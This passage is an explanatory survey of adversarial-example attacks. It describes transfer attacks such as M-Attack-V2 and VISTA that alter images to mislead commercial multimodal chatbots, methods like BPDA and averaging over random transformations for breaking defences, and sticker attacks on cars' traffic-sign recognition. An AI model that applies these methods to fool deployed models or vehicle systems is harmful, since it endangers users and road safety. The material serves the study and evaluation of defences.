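It's also hard for an attacker to know when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that attacks often succeeded on the substitute almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising for much longer. With more time, one attack's success rate on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. But against a target trained on adversarial examples, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the substitute kept improving. Without querying the target, an attacker can't detect that peak.

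### When the substitute is a poor match

Many experiments give the attacker an unrealistically good substitute model, trained on the same data as the target. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, noticed this when they tried to test commercial services and didn't know how to train a suitable substitute. They identify three ways a substitute may differ from the target, which are the source of its data, its architecture, and the balance between classes.

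To measure the effects, they built classifiers for three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They collected one set of pictures from Bing and another from Google, so that the attacker and the target could use different data for the same task. They also used three architectures and four class balances, and ran about 13,000 tests. Mismatches in data source, architecture, and class balance all noticeably reduced the attacks' success.

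Alecci and colleagues found that classifiers were easier to fool on the class that was rarer in their training data. A classifier trained on few images of dogs may already favour "cat" in doubtful cases. They also found that simple ways of obscuring an image, which need no gradients, were effective. An attacker who only wants to cause an error, and doesn't care about hiding the change, may not need a substitute model.

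### M-Attack-V2

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* introduces M-Attack-V2, a targeted transfer attack on chatbots that accept images. The attacker alters a picture so that the chatbot describes it as if it were a different one. M-Attack-V2 has produced some of the strongest recent results against commercial models.

The substitutes are four public versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The attack crops the picture at random, runs the crop through each version, and alters the picture to bring the crop's embedding closer to the target picture's. Its predecessor, M-Attack, used one random crop of each picture per step, and the gradients from successive steps were almost perpendicular, even where the crops overlapped. One reason is that these networks divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so moving the crop by a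 few pixels changes the contents of every patch and therefore the gradient. Cropping the target picture also kept changing the target embedding.

M-Attack-V2 averages over K crops at each step and adds P extra pictures that resemble the target. It minimises

(1/K) Σ_k [ D(f(T_k(x′)), y_0) + (λ/P) Σ_p D(f(T_k(x′)), y_p) ]

where x′ is the altered picture, T_k is a random crop, f is a substitute and D measures the difference between two embeddings. The target picture's embedding is y_0, the extra pictures' embeddings are y_p, and λ sets how much the extra pictures count. The main experiments used ten crops, two extra pictures and λ = 0.3. The method also uses momentum, and chooses substitutes with patches of different sizes.

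If σ² is the variance of the gradient from one crop and ρ is the average correlation between the random parts of two crops' gradients, the variance of the averaged gradient is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)·ρσ²

Averaging over ten crops reduces the variance to a tenth if there is no correlation, but only to about a fifth if the correlation is 0.1. With correlation, adding more crops eventually stops helping. In practice, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2.

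The researchers ran 300 steps on 100 image pairs with a budget of ε = 16. They asked each chatbot to describe the altered picture, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the description's similarity to the target. A score of 0.3 counted as a success. A stricter measure required the description to match every keyword people had chosen for the target.

| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, every keyword | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
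|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% | 97% |

The attack clearly works on models whose weights the researchers have never seen, but its exact success rates are uncertain. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Other runs in the paper, apparently with the same settings, gave 64% to 69% on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and 58% to 72% on GPT-6 Luna. The larger test gave lower rates on all five models it covered. The keyword results suggest that many successful attacks conveyed only part of the target picture.

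Success depended heavily on the perturbation budget. Halving it to 8 reduced the success rate to 51% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 44% on GPT-6 Astra, and at 4 the rates were 20% and 13%. At the full budget of 16, adding two substitute models that weren't versions of CLIP raised the rates to 75% and 73%.

Earlier attacks did far worse under the same conditions. AttackVLM, which matches whole images using a single substitute model, succeeded at most 3% of the time on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. SGHA-Attack, a 2026 method, did no better, although it used three versions of CLIP. Using several substitutes is therefore not enough if the attack still fits them too closely.

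M-Attack-V2 sends no queries to the target while computing a perturbation, but the researchers chose its substitute models by testing combinations on three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. A real attacker can now copy their choices, though these may not suit later models. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 96% to 100% of images against GPT-5, depending on how long the model reasoned, and on about 60% against the two GPT-6 models that were hardest to attack. The judge and some other settings changed between these tests, which may account for part of the drop.

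Processing the image first can also weaken the attack. One method, purification, adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. In tests on older chatbots, the heaviest setting reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 99% to 7%. But that setting comes close to redrawing the picture, so it might also remove details that ordinary users need. JPEG compression reduced the success rate only to 97%.

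### Asking which parts of the image matter

Different models rely on different parts of an image, so a perturbation computed on a substitute model may be in the wrong place to fool the model under attack. For example, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that M-Attack succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 but only 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. M-Attack did much better on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the M-Attack-V2 experiments, but those used different target pictures and a different judge.

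The VISTA attack covers parts of an image and asks a chatbot to describe what remains. If covering a region changes the description a lot, that region gets more of the perturbation. All the gradients still come from white-box substitute models. The attacker can query either an open model, which makes this a pure transfer attack, or the target itself.

| Attack, 100 image pairs, ε = 16 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
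|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| VISTA, questions to an open model | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, 121 queries to the target | 97% | 85% | 70% |

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing this guidance cut the success rate of the version that queried the target from 70% to 19%. Querying the target instead of an open model added only four to six points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. An attacker worried about detection would probably do better to use the open model and avoid the 121 queries to the target.

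### A taxonomy of black-box attacks

VISTA's two versions would both count as black-box under most definitions, although only one needs access to the target beforehand. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four features of the attacker's situation:

- **Query access:** whether the attacker can send inputs and adapt to the answers before the real attack.
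- **Feedback:** whether each answer contains only a label, the top few scores, or every score.
- **Quality of data:** whether the attacker's own data overlaps completely, partly or not at all with the kind of data used to train the target.
- **Quantity of data:** whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

They treat the use of ready-made models as an additional feature, since someone who downloads a model benefits from the data it was trained on without having that data.

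The taxonomy has 24 combinations, and the review found no attacks for half of them. Some of these gaps are realistic. An attacker can easily collect many pictures from the web that only partly resemble the target's training data, but no attack in the review was designed for this. Only one was designed for services that return the top few scores, as many commercial ones do. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to this case and it beat the existing method, but an attack that used only the label mostly did better still. Researchers evidently haven't worked out how to use the extra scores well.

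The review also found unfair comparisons. One method, ODS-RGF, used four substitutes to guide its queries, and its developers showed that it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which used no substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four substitutes in a simple way, first trying images computed on the substitutes and then running the Square Attack only on those that failed to transfer.

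| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, with substitutes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after trying substitutes | 100% | 117 |

An average of 117 queries would fit within many rate limits, so a provider can't assume that blocking thousands of queries will stop this kind of attack. Wang and colleagues found that several newer pure transfer attacks did worse than older ones that the newer attacks' developers could have tested against.

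Suya and colleagues also object to comparing transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, because some methods take much longer per step than others and an attacker cares about the time available. In one of their tests, an attack that looked slightly worse after 100 steps did better when both had the same running time, because each of its steps took about half as long. They also recommend harder tests, with targeted attacks, smaller budgets and models trained to resist attacks, because many methods score close to 100% on the easy ones.

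### White-box, query and transfer attacks compared

The table below summarizes the experiments on image models. The success rates come from different models, budgets and goals, so they give a range but can't be used to rank the three approaches.

| | White-box attack | Query attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | The target's architecture, weights and preprocessing | Permission to send many inputs and read scores or labels | One or more substitutes for a similar task, and one chance to submit the altered input |
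| **Cost** | One forward and one backward pass per step, often seconds in total | About 2,000 to 100,000 queries per image in the tests with scores, or about 100 with good substitutes | Usually seconds to minutes of computation per image, plus any training of substitutes |
| **Reliability** | Close to 100% on undefended classifiers, and the attacker can check the result privately | Above 95% with scores and enough queries, but 20% with labels alone and 10,000 queries | From under 1% to 99%, depending on the method, goal and target, and the attacker can't check without querying the target |
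| **Traces left with the target's operator** | None before the altered input arrives | A long series of similar inputs, unless the model runs on the attacker's own hardware | None before the altered input arrives, though repeated failures would leave a record |

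## Why defences are tested against attackers with full access

A failed transfer attack reveals little about the target, because the attacker may have chosen a poor substitute model. Researchers testing a defence therefore usually give the attacker the weights, the architecture and a full description of the defence. They do this even when they don't expect a real attacker to have all of this.

### The case for assuming the worst

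Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed a similar question in cryptography in 1883. He argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, so that only the key has to stay secret. An army can change a key quickly, but it can't easily hide or replace a design that thousands of people use.

A model's weights only partly fit the role of Kerckhoffs's secret key. Like keys, they can differ between two systems with the same design. But a phone app that contains a model gives the weights to everyone who installs it, and replacing them means retraining the model, after which old perturbations may still work. Gmail's retrained copy of Magika had this weakness. The secret encryption key that Google added later is much closer to the kind of key Kerckhoffs meant.

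In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) accept that a developer may keep the weights secret, but think a convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. Carlini and Wagner had earlier called full access a realistic assumption as well as a cautious one, because someone who can query a model can train a substitute and attack that.

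Testing against attackers with full access also covers attackers whom the developer hasn't thought of. A model is robust on an image if no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. Every attacker who stays within the budget will then fail, whatever they know about the model, because knowledge only helps them find a harmful perturbation that already exists. A failed search can't prove that there is none, but a search with exact gradients is usually the most thorough one available.

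Weaker tests make models look more robust than they are and can rank them wrongly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 defended ImageNet classifiers against 100 steps of PGD and against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, with pixel changes limited to 4 levels out of 255. For the 11 that did worst under PGD, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points. One of these models scored 48.4% under PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack, which put it behind another that scored 46.0% and 43.1%.

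### Defensive distillation

The best-known example of a weak test is defensive distillation. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted it by making both networks the same size and changing the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

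The constant T is the temperature. An ordinary classifier uses T = 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run the training images through it and record the probabilities it gives each class.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture, also at T = 100, using these probabilities as the labels.
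4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a plain label. If the first network gives a digit a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1, the second network learns that the two shapes are similar. Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother classifier, whose output would change less when an attacker altered the input.

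The defence appeared highly effective. On handwritten digits, it cut the success rate of an existing attack from about 95% to under 0.5% and shrank the gradients that the attack relied on by a factor of 10³⁰. The attack repeatedly chose the pair of pixels that seemed to help the target class most, set them fully on or off, and stopped if it had not succeeded after changing 112 pixels.

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner made small changes to the same attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by 100 before computing the probabilities, used a simpler rule for scoring pixels, and changed one pixel at a time. On the distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed about 45. They concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair,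 because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

Carlini and Wagner soon raised the success rate to 100% under all three of the usual distance measures (L0, L2 and L∞), using attacks they had designed around the gap between logits. The distilled networks required somewhat larger changes, with the average Euclidean distance rising from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on small colour photographs. But when Carlini and Wagner trained digit classifiers at temperatures from 1 to 100, the distance had almost no correlation with the temperature, even though the old attack's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose.

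### How the gradients vanished

During training at temperature T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce much larger logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the total size of the logits averaged 482 on the distilled network and 5.8 on an ordinary one. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided by 100.

Suppose this happened to the stop-sign classifier, and its logits of 6, 2 and 1 became 600, 200 and 100. The probability of "speed limit" would be about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero and the probability of "stop" to exactly one. The slope of the "speed limit" probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is also zero, so an attack that follows the slopes of the probabilities has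 no direction in which to change the image.

Dividing the logits by 100 gives 6, 2 and 1 again, and the slope returns to about 0.018. This doesn't change any of the classifier's answers, because dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest. So lowering the temperature after training can't have moved the boundary between "stop" and "speed limit", and only made the classifier more confident on both sides of it.

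An attacker can also fool the distilled network without using its gradients. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples that made an ordinary network very confident in the wrong answer, and many of them also fooled the distilled network.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that defensive distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, and it still did so after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits. Their stronger attack always succeeded under the same distance measure, so adversarial examples existed and the single-step attack was failing to find them. Carlini and Wagner advise anyone who sees an attack fail to find out why before crediting the defence.

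### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues studied cases where the design of the defence itself causes this, which they call obfuscated gradients, and describe three causes:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or one that causes numerical errors.
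- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the input or the network at random each time, so a single gradient describes only one random draw.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence processes the image in a long loop, and multiplying the slopes of all the repetitions gives a number close to zero or an enormous one.

An evaluator can often detect masking from the results of the attacks, without knowing its cause:

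| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step beats many small ones | The longer search should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Someone with the weights could run the black-box attack too |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | A working gradient should be a better guide than chance |
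| A much larger budget doesn't increase success | The attacker has many more perturbations to choose from |
| The attack sometimes fails with no limit on the change | The attacker could replace the whole image |

The sign in the first row applies only when the attacker computes the gradients on the model under test. On a different model, one large step can do better than many small ones for reasons unrelated to masking, as happened in the transfer experiments on VGG-16 and ViT. Athalye and colleagues also warn that these signs may not reveal every case of masking.

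### Restoring a useful gradient

An attacker can get past a step with no usable slope by replacing it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The forward pass still runs the real defence, so the attacker sees its true output. The straight-through estimator described earlier is a special case of BPDA. It works when the step returns an image much like the one it received, as JPEG compression does. Other steps need a closer approximation.

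Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because 0.66 is greater than 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, so the slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues used this stand-in for position k out of l:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66, this gives 0.56 in the first position, 0.06 in the sixth and 0 in the last four. Rounding every positive value up to 1 recovers the real encoding. The paper's instruction to round down must be a mistake, since that would make every value 0. The stand-in has a slope of 1 in the first six positions, so the backward pass can carry the gradient from the network to the pixel.

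The researchers who designed thermometer encoding tested it on small colour photographs with their own attack, which left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8 levels out of 255. BPDA left 0% at that budget and 1% at half of it. When the researchers also trained the network on adversarial examples, they reported 80% accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Adversarial examples transferred from another model had already lowered the 80% to 67% in their own paper, which was a warning sign.

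An attacker can deal with randomness by averaging gradients over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. One defence randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros before classifying it. Its designers had called an attack over many more of these random patterns "computationally impossible", but the attacker needs only a sample of them at each step. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

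If a defence processes the image in a long loop, the attacker can limit the search to images that the loop would leave unchanged, and then doesn't have to compute a gradient through the loop.

### Which of the nine defences fell

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine were presented as resistant to white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

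| Defence | Accuracy left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 0% | Fell |
| Transforming the input, for example by compressing it or rebuilding it from clean patches | 0% | Fell |
| Switching off neurons at random | 0% | Fell |
| Random resizing and padding | 0% | Fell |
| Detecting attacks from the distances between an input and its neighbours | 5% | Fell |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards a more probable one | 9% | Fell |
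| Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar generated one | 55% | Fell in part |
| Adversarial training by Mądry's group | 47% | Held |
| Cascade adversarial training | 15% | Held |

The defences used different images and budgets, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Four of the papers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the defence alone. "Held" means the new attacks didn't contradict the designers' claims. For cascade adversarial training, the claim was only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, while the method from Mądry's group kept over 70% at the same budget.

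Defense-GAN did better than the others partly because it unintentionally altered the images it was given. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images its generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have passed these to the classifier unchanged, but the real version reproduced them imperfectly, which often made the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time.

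### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, designers increasingly tried to attack their own defences using full knowledge of how the defences worked, but many did it badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, 2020) examined 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, whose designers had attempted such attacks, and presented attacks that got past all 13.

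No single technique worked against every defence. One network kept only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumped whenever a different set of units became the largest. Tramèr's group estimated a smoother gradient by testing many small random changes to the input, much as a query attack does, even though they had the weights and could compute exact gradients. In general, the group recommends attacks that are as simple as possible and aimed at the most important part of the defence.

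### What a sound evaluation includes

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defence's designers then change it, they need a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final attack to the test data that researchers hold back when training a model.

An attack with full access to a model's weights is adaptive only if it also takes the defence into account. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) built a detector that compares an image with a large set of text prompts and looks for unusual patterns of similarity. In their standard tests, the attacker has full access to the underlying model but tries only to change the label it gives the image. They also ran attacks that take the detector into account,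 because an attacker who knows about it would try to fool the model and the detector at once.

Evaluators should run several attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 and 2 out of four, and another fools it only on image 3. The better attack alone reduces accuracy to 50%, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 25%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, some white-box and some black-box, and needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool. Including a black-box attack helps reveal gradient masking, because that attack doesn't depend on the defence's gradients. A fixed set of attacks can't anticipate every new defence, so a good AutoAttack score doesn't replace testing with an adaptive attack.

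The evaluator also has to check that each attack has converged, meaning that more effort would make little difference. To check this, they can add steps and restarts until the model's accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defence. They reject any artificial cap on the attacker's computation, since a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one hasn't made the model more robust. They also ask designers to release the defence's code and the trained model.

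### Current robustness scores

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain the main public ranking of defended image classifiers. These were the top entries in their tables as of May 2026:

| Images | Budget | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
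| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The undefended models in the tables for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet all score 0.00% under attack, so the best defences do help. But an attacker using changes half the usual size can still fool the top ImageNet model on about a quarter of the images it would otherwise get right. Progress has also been slow. The best 2019 model in the CIFAR-10 table scores 59.53% at the L∞ budget, about 14 points below the leading 2024 model. The ranking may omit newer work, since Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* indicates that the project's code last changed in about March 2025.

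To keep the scores reliable, RobustBench generally excludes defences that give zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop, unless they come with a proof. These features are close to the three causes of obfuscated gradients, and excluding them means a standard attack usually gives a fair estimate of robustness. However, the ranking therefore provides little information about randomised or image-purifying defences. RobustBench invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks that lower a model's score, and aims to report the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

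Such a correction may explain why two sources disagree about a model called MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust model on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy at the L∞ budget. RobustBench now gives it 73.10%, which puts it second.

Defending a model against the strongest attackers can make it less accurate for ordinary users. Bunzel compared 30 defended ImageNet models with undefended models of the same architecture and found that the defended ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. A developer who expects only weak attackers might reasonably decide against such a defence, but white-box results still show how much protection it provides in return for the lost accuracy.

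### Access for outside auditors

Athalye and colleagues could rebuild all nine defences because their designers had published the methods, and in four cases the complete code. An outside auditor can't do this with a closed commercial model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss too much. With access to the weights, activations and gradients, auditors can run stronger attacks, study how the model produces its answers, and retrain it slightly to look for abilities that normally stay hidden. They also want auditors to see documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

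Experience with defensive distillation supports giving auditors full access, at least for testing attacks. A model can stop one attack almost completely and still be fooled by a slightly different one, and an auditor who can only query the model may not be able to tell why an attack failed.

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about sharing weights and gradients. Every additional person with a copy of the weights is another possible source of a leak, and the architecture and training methods may be trade secrets. Gradients can also reveal weights. For a linear model, a single input gradient reveals all of them. Each gradient from a larger network reveals less, but a developer would still want to control how many it releases.

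Casper's group proposes ways to reduce these risks. To use exact gradients, auditors could run their tests on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights, or work at a secure site, under contracts with penalties for disclosure. The group also wants auditors to disclose what access they had in every audit, so that readers don't take a failed black-box attack as evidence that stronger attacks would fail too.

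European rules allow white-box audits but don't make them routine. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them through an interface or other technical means, including their source code. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over these models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to give evaluation teams adequate access, which depends on the risk and the type of test. For high-risk AI systems, the Act also requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but it doesn't specify how much access testers should assume an attacker has.

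## From success in the laboratory to risk in deployed systems

Deciding when a defence is "appropriate" under the EU's AI Act means judging how likely a harmful attack is. A white-box success rate isn't enough to judge this, because it measures only how often a computed perturbation fools the model. The attacker must also get the necessary access to the model, deliver the altered input, get it past the rest of the system and avoid detection. They also need a reason to choose this attack over a simpler one that might work.

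### The steps between an optimisation and harm

To make real cars misread a real stop sign, an attacker needs the weights of the car's vision model, or a good substitute, and has to print the perturbation as stickers. Even then, the car's software may combine many video frames, a driver may be watching the road, and a passer-by might report the stickers. An attacker who only wants cars to miss the sign could cover it instead.

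The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements. Each percentage assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works on the attacker's own copy | 95% | 95% |
| That copy is close enough to the car's model | 50% | 48% |
| The stickers survive printing, light and camera angle | 70% | 33% |
| The rest of the car's software accepts the wrong sign | 40% | 13% |
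| Nobody removes the stickers or corrects the car in time | 80% | 11% |
| The attacker prefers this to covering the sign | 5% | 0.5% |

Together, the first five rows give an 11% chance that one attempt causes harm. The last row concerns what attackers choose to do, so 0.5% is the share of would-be saboteurs who would pick this method and succeed. If the attacker had the car's own weights, the second row would rise to 100% and the chance of harm per attempt to 21%.

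A low chance of success per attempt can still add up over many attempts. If each attempt had an 11% chance and the attempts were independent, an attacker who put stickers on 20 signs would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since a poor substitute model would spoil all 20.

Facebook's defences against spam show how much the rest of a system can matter. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe four layers that a spammer has to get through:

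1. Is a script or bot performing the action?
2. Did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. Does the account behave like an ordinary user's?
4. Does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity?

The image classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the fourth layer. The first layer would probably stop a query attack that sent thousands of pictures in a short time. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get a different response the next time, so the responses aren't very useful for improving an attack.

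Extra components don't always help the defender, as the attack on Gmail through its public file-type model showed. But an attacker with perfect knowledge of one model may know very little about the system around it.

### Three sticker attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured how well published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and tried three attacks that use stickers to keep the software from detecting a sign. The attacks were SIB, FTE and RP2, the last of which comes from the group behind the road-sign stickers described earlier.

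None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the published ones or better. Wang's group computed each attack on two substitute models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, with one car recognising both, which made five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks, two models and five pairs gave 30 combinations.

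The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park in bright afternoon sun. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when it should have. Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
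| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

FTE had the highest published success rate of these attacks but did worst, failing on all four of these car models. The FTE paper had also reported fooling a commercial car, but it did not name the model.

The two successful combinations worked on all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the speed-limit signs under every attack. So for stop signs, this car was easier to fool than the research models in the original papers. Wang and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that its maker may have tuned the software to avoid false alarms. They told the manufacturers the results and did not name the car publicly.

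The original papers measured transfer mostly between research models, so the two averages come from different tests. Three runs in one place at walking-to-cycling speed can't show how well the attacks would work in rain or on a fast road. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

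An older test, described in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019), went better for the attacker. Engineers at the car-electronics supplier Harman computed altered speed-limit signs on a classifier they had trained themselves. They combined Carlini and Wagner's attack with Expectation over Transformation and added a penalty on colour, because a small red mark on a black-and-white sign can have a lower L2 distance than a grey one but is much easier to spot. Grey marks can pass for wear or sun damage.

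Morgulis and colleagues first guessed that under 5% of such signs would fool a system they couldn't see inside, but they report that their signs consistently fooled a production car in drive-by tests. A white-box attack with a visual penalty can therefore carry over to a real car, though Wang's results suggest that we shouldn't expect the same attack to work on other cars too.

### Why a stored sign changes the odds

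Part of the explanation may be what the cars do after they detect a sign. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory and treated it as present until they had passed its position, however long that took.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. Suppose the approach contains five such moments and the attack has a 50% chance at each:

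- Hiding a real sign succeeds 0.5⁵ = 3% of the time.
- Making a false sign appear succeeds 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% of the time.

Researchers usually report the average success over all video frames, which would be 50% in both cases.

Experimenters measure success over stretches of road, not at these exact moments, so Wang and colleagues adapted the calculation. For n stretches with hiding rates f_1 to f_n, the overall success rate is

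S = Π_i f_i^(d / nvt)

where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. The exponent is the number of chances to detect the sign in each stretch.

They then measured the three attacks in white-box conditions, each on the research model its designers had used, over six stretches of 5 metres.

| Attack | Success in the worst stretch | Average success | Estimated success against a car with memory |
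|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 3.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly from beyond 20 metres, but between 5 and 10 metres the model detected it in 90% of frames. At 30 miles per hour, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if the car needs a full second to store a sign, and about 2% if it needs half a second. The 6.6% is an average over three speeds and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second.

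The formula assumes the chances are independent. In practice, a given set of stickers in a given light may tend to work or fail throughout an approach, which would make the true rates higher. SIB's 45.1% also shows that memory doesn't defeat every white-box attack.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the commercial cars. The one car without it also resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Poor transfer probably explains much of the rest. On six other research models, the three attacks hid the sign in an average of 39.1% of frames, which the memory formula reduces to 12.6%.

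False signs may be the greater danger. For SIB's method of making a sign appear, the same reasoning gives rates of 87.6% with white-box access and 64.2% on other models. These are estimates because Wang and colleagues did not test the method on the commercial cars.

Memory can also make an improvement to an attack irrelevant. One refinement raised a false sign's average success rate per frame by about 22 percentage points, but raised its estimated success rate against a car with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

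Whether an attacker's stickers make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign depends on how the car handles conflicting detections. If the car keeps its first detection, the stickers have to work from far away, but if later detections replace earlier ones, the stickers may have to work close up.

### What phishers do

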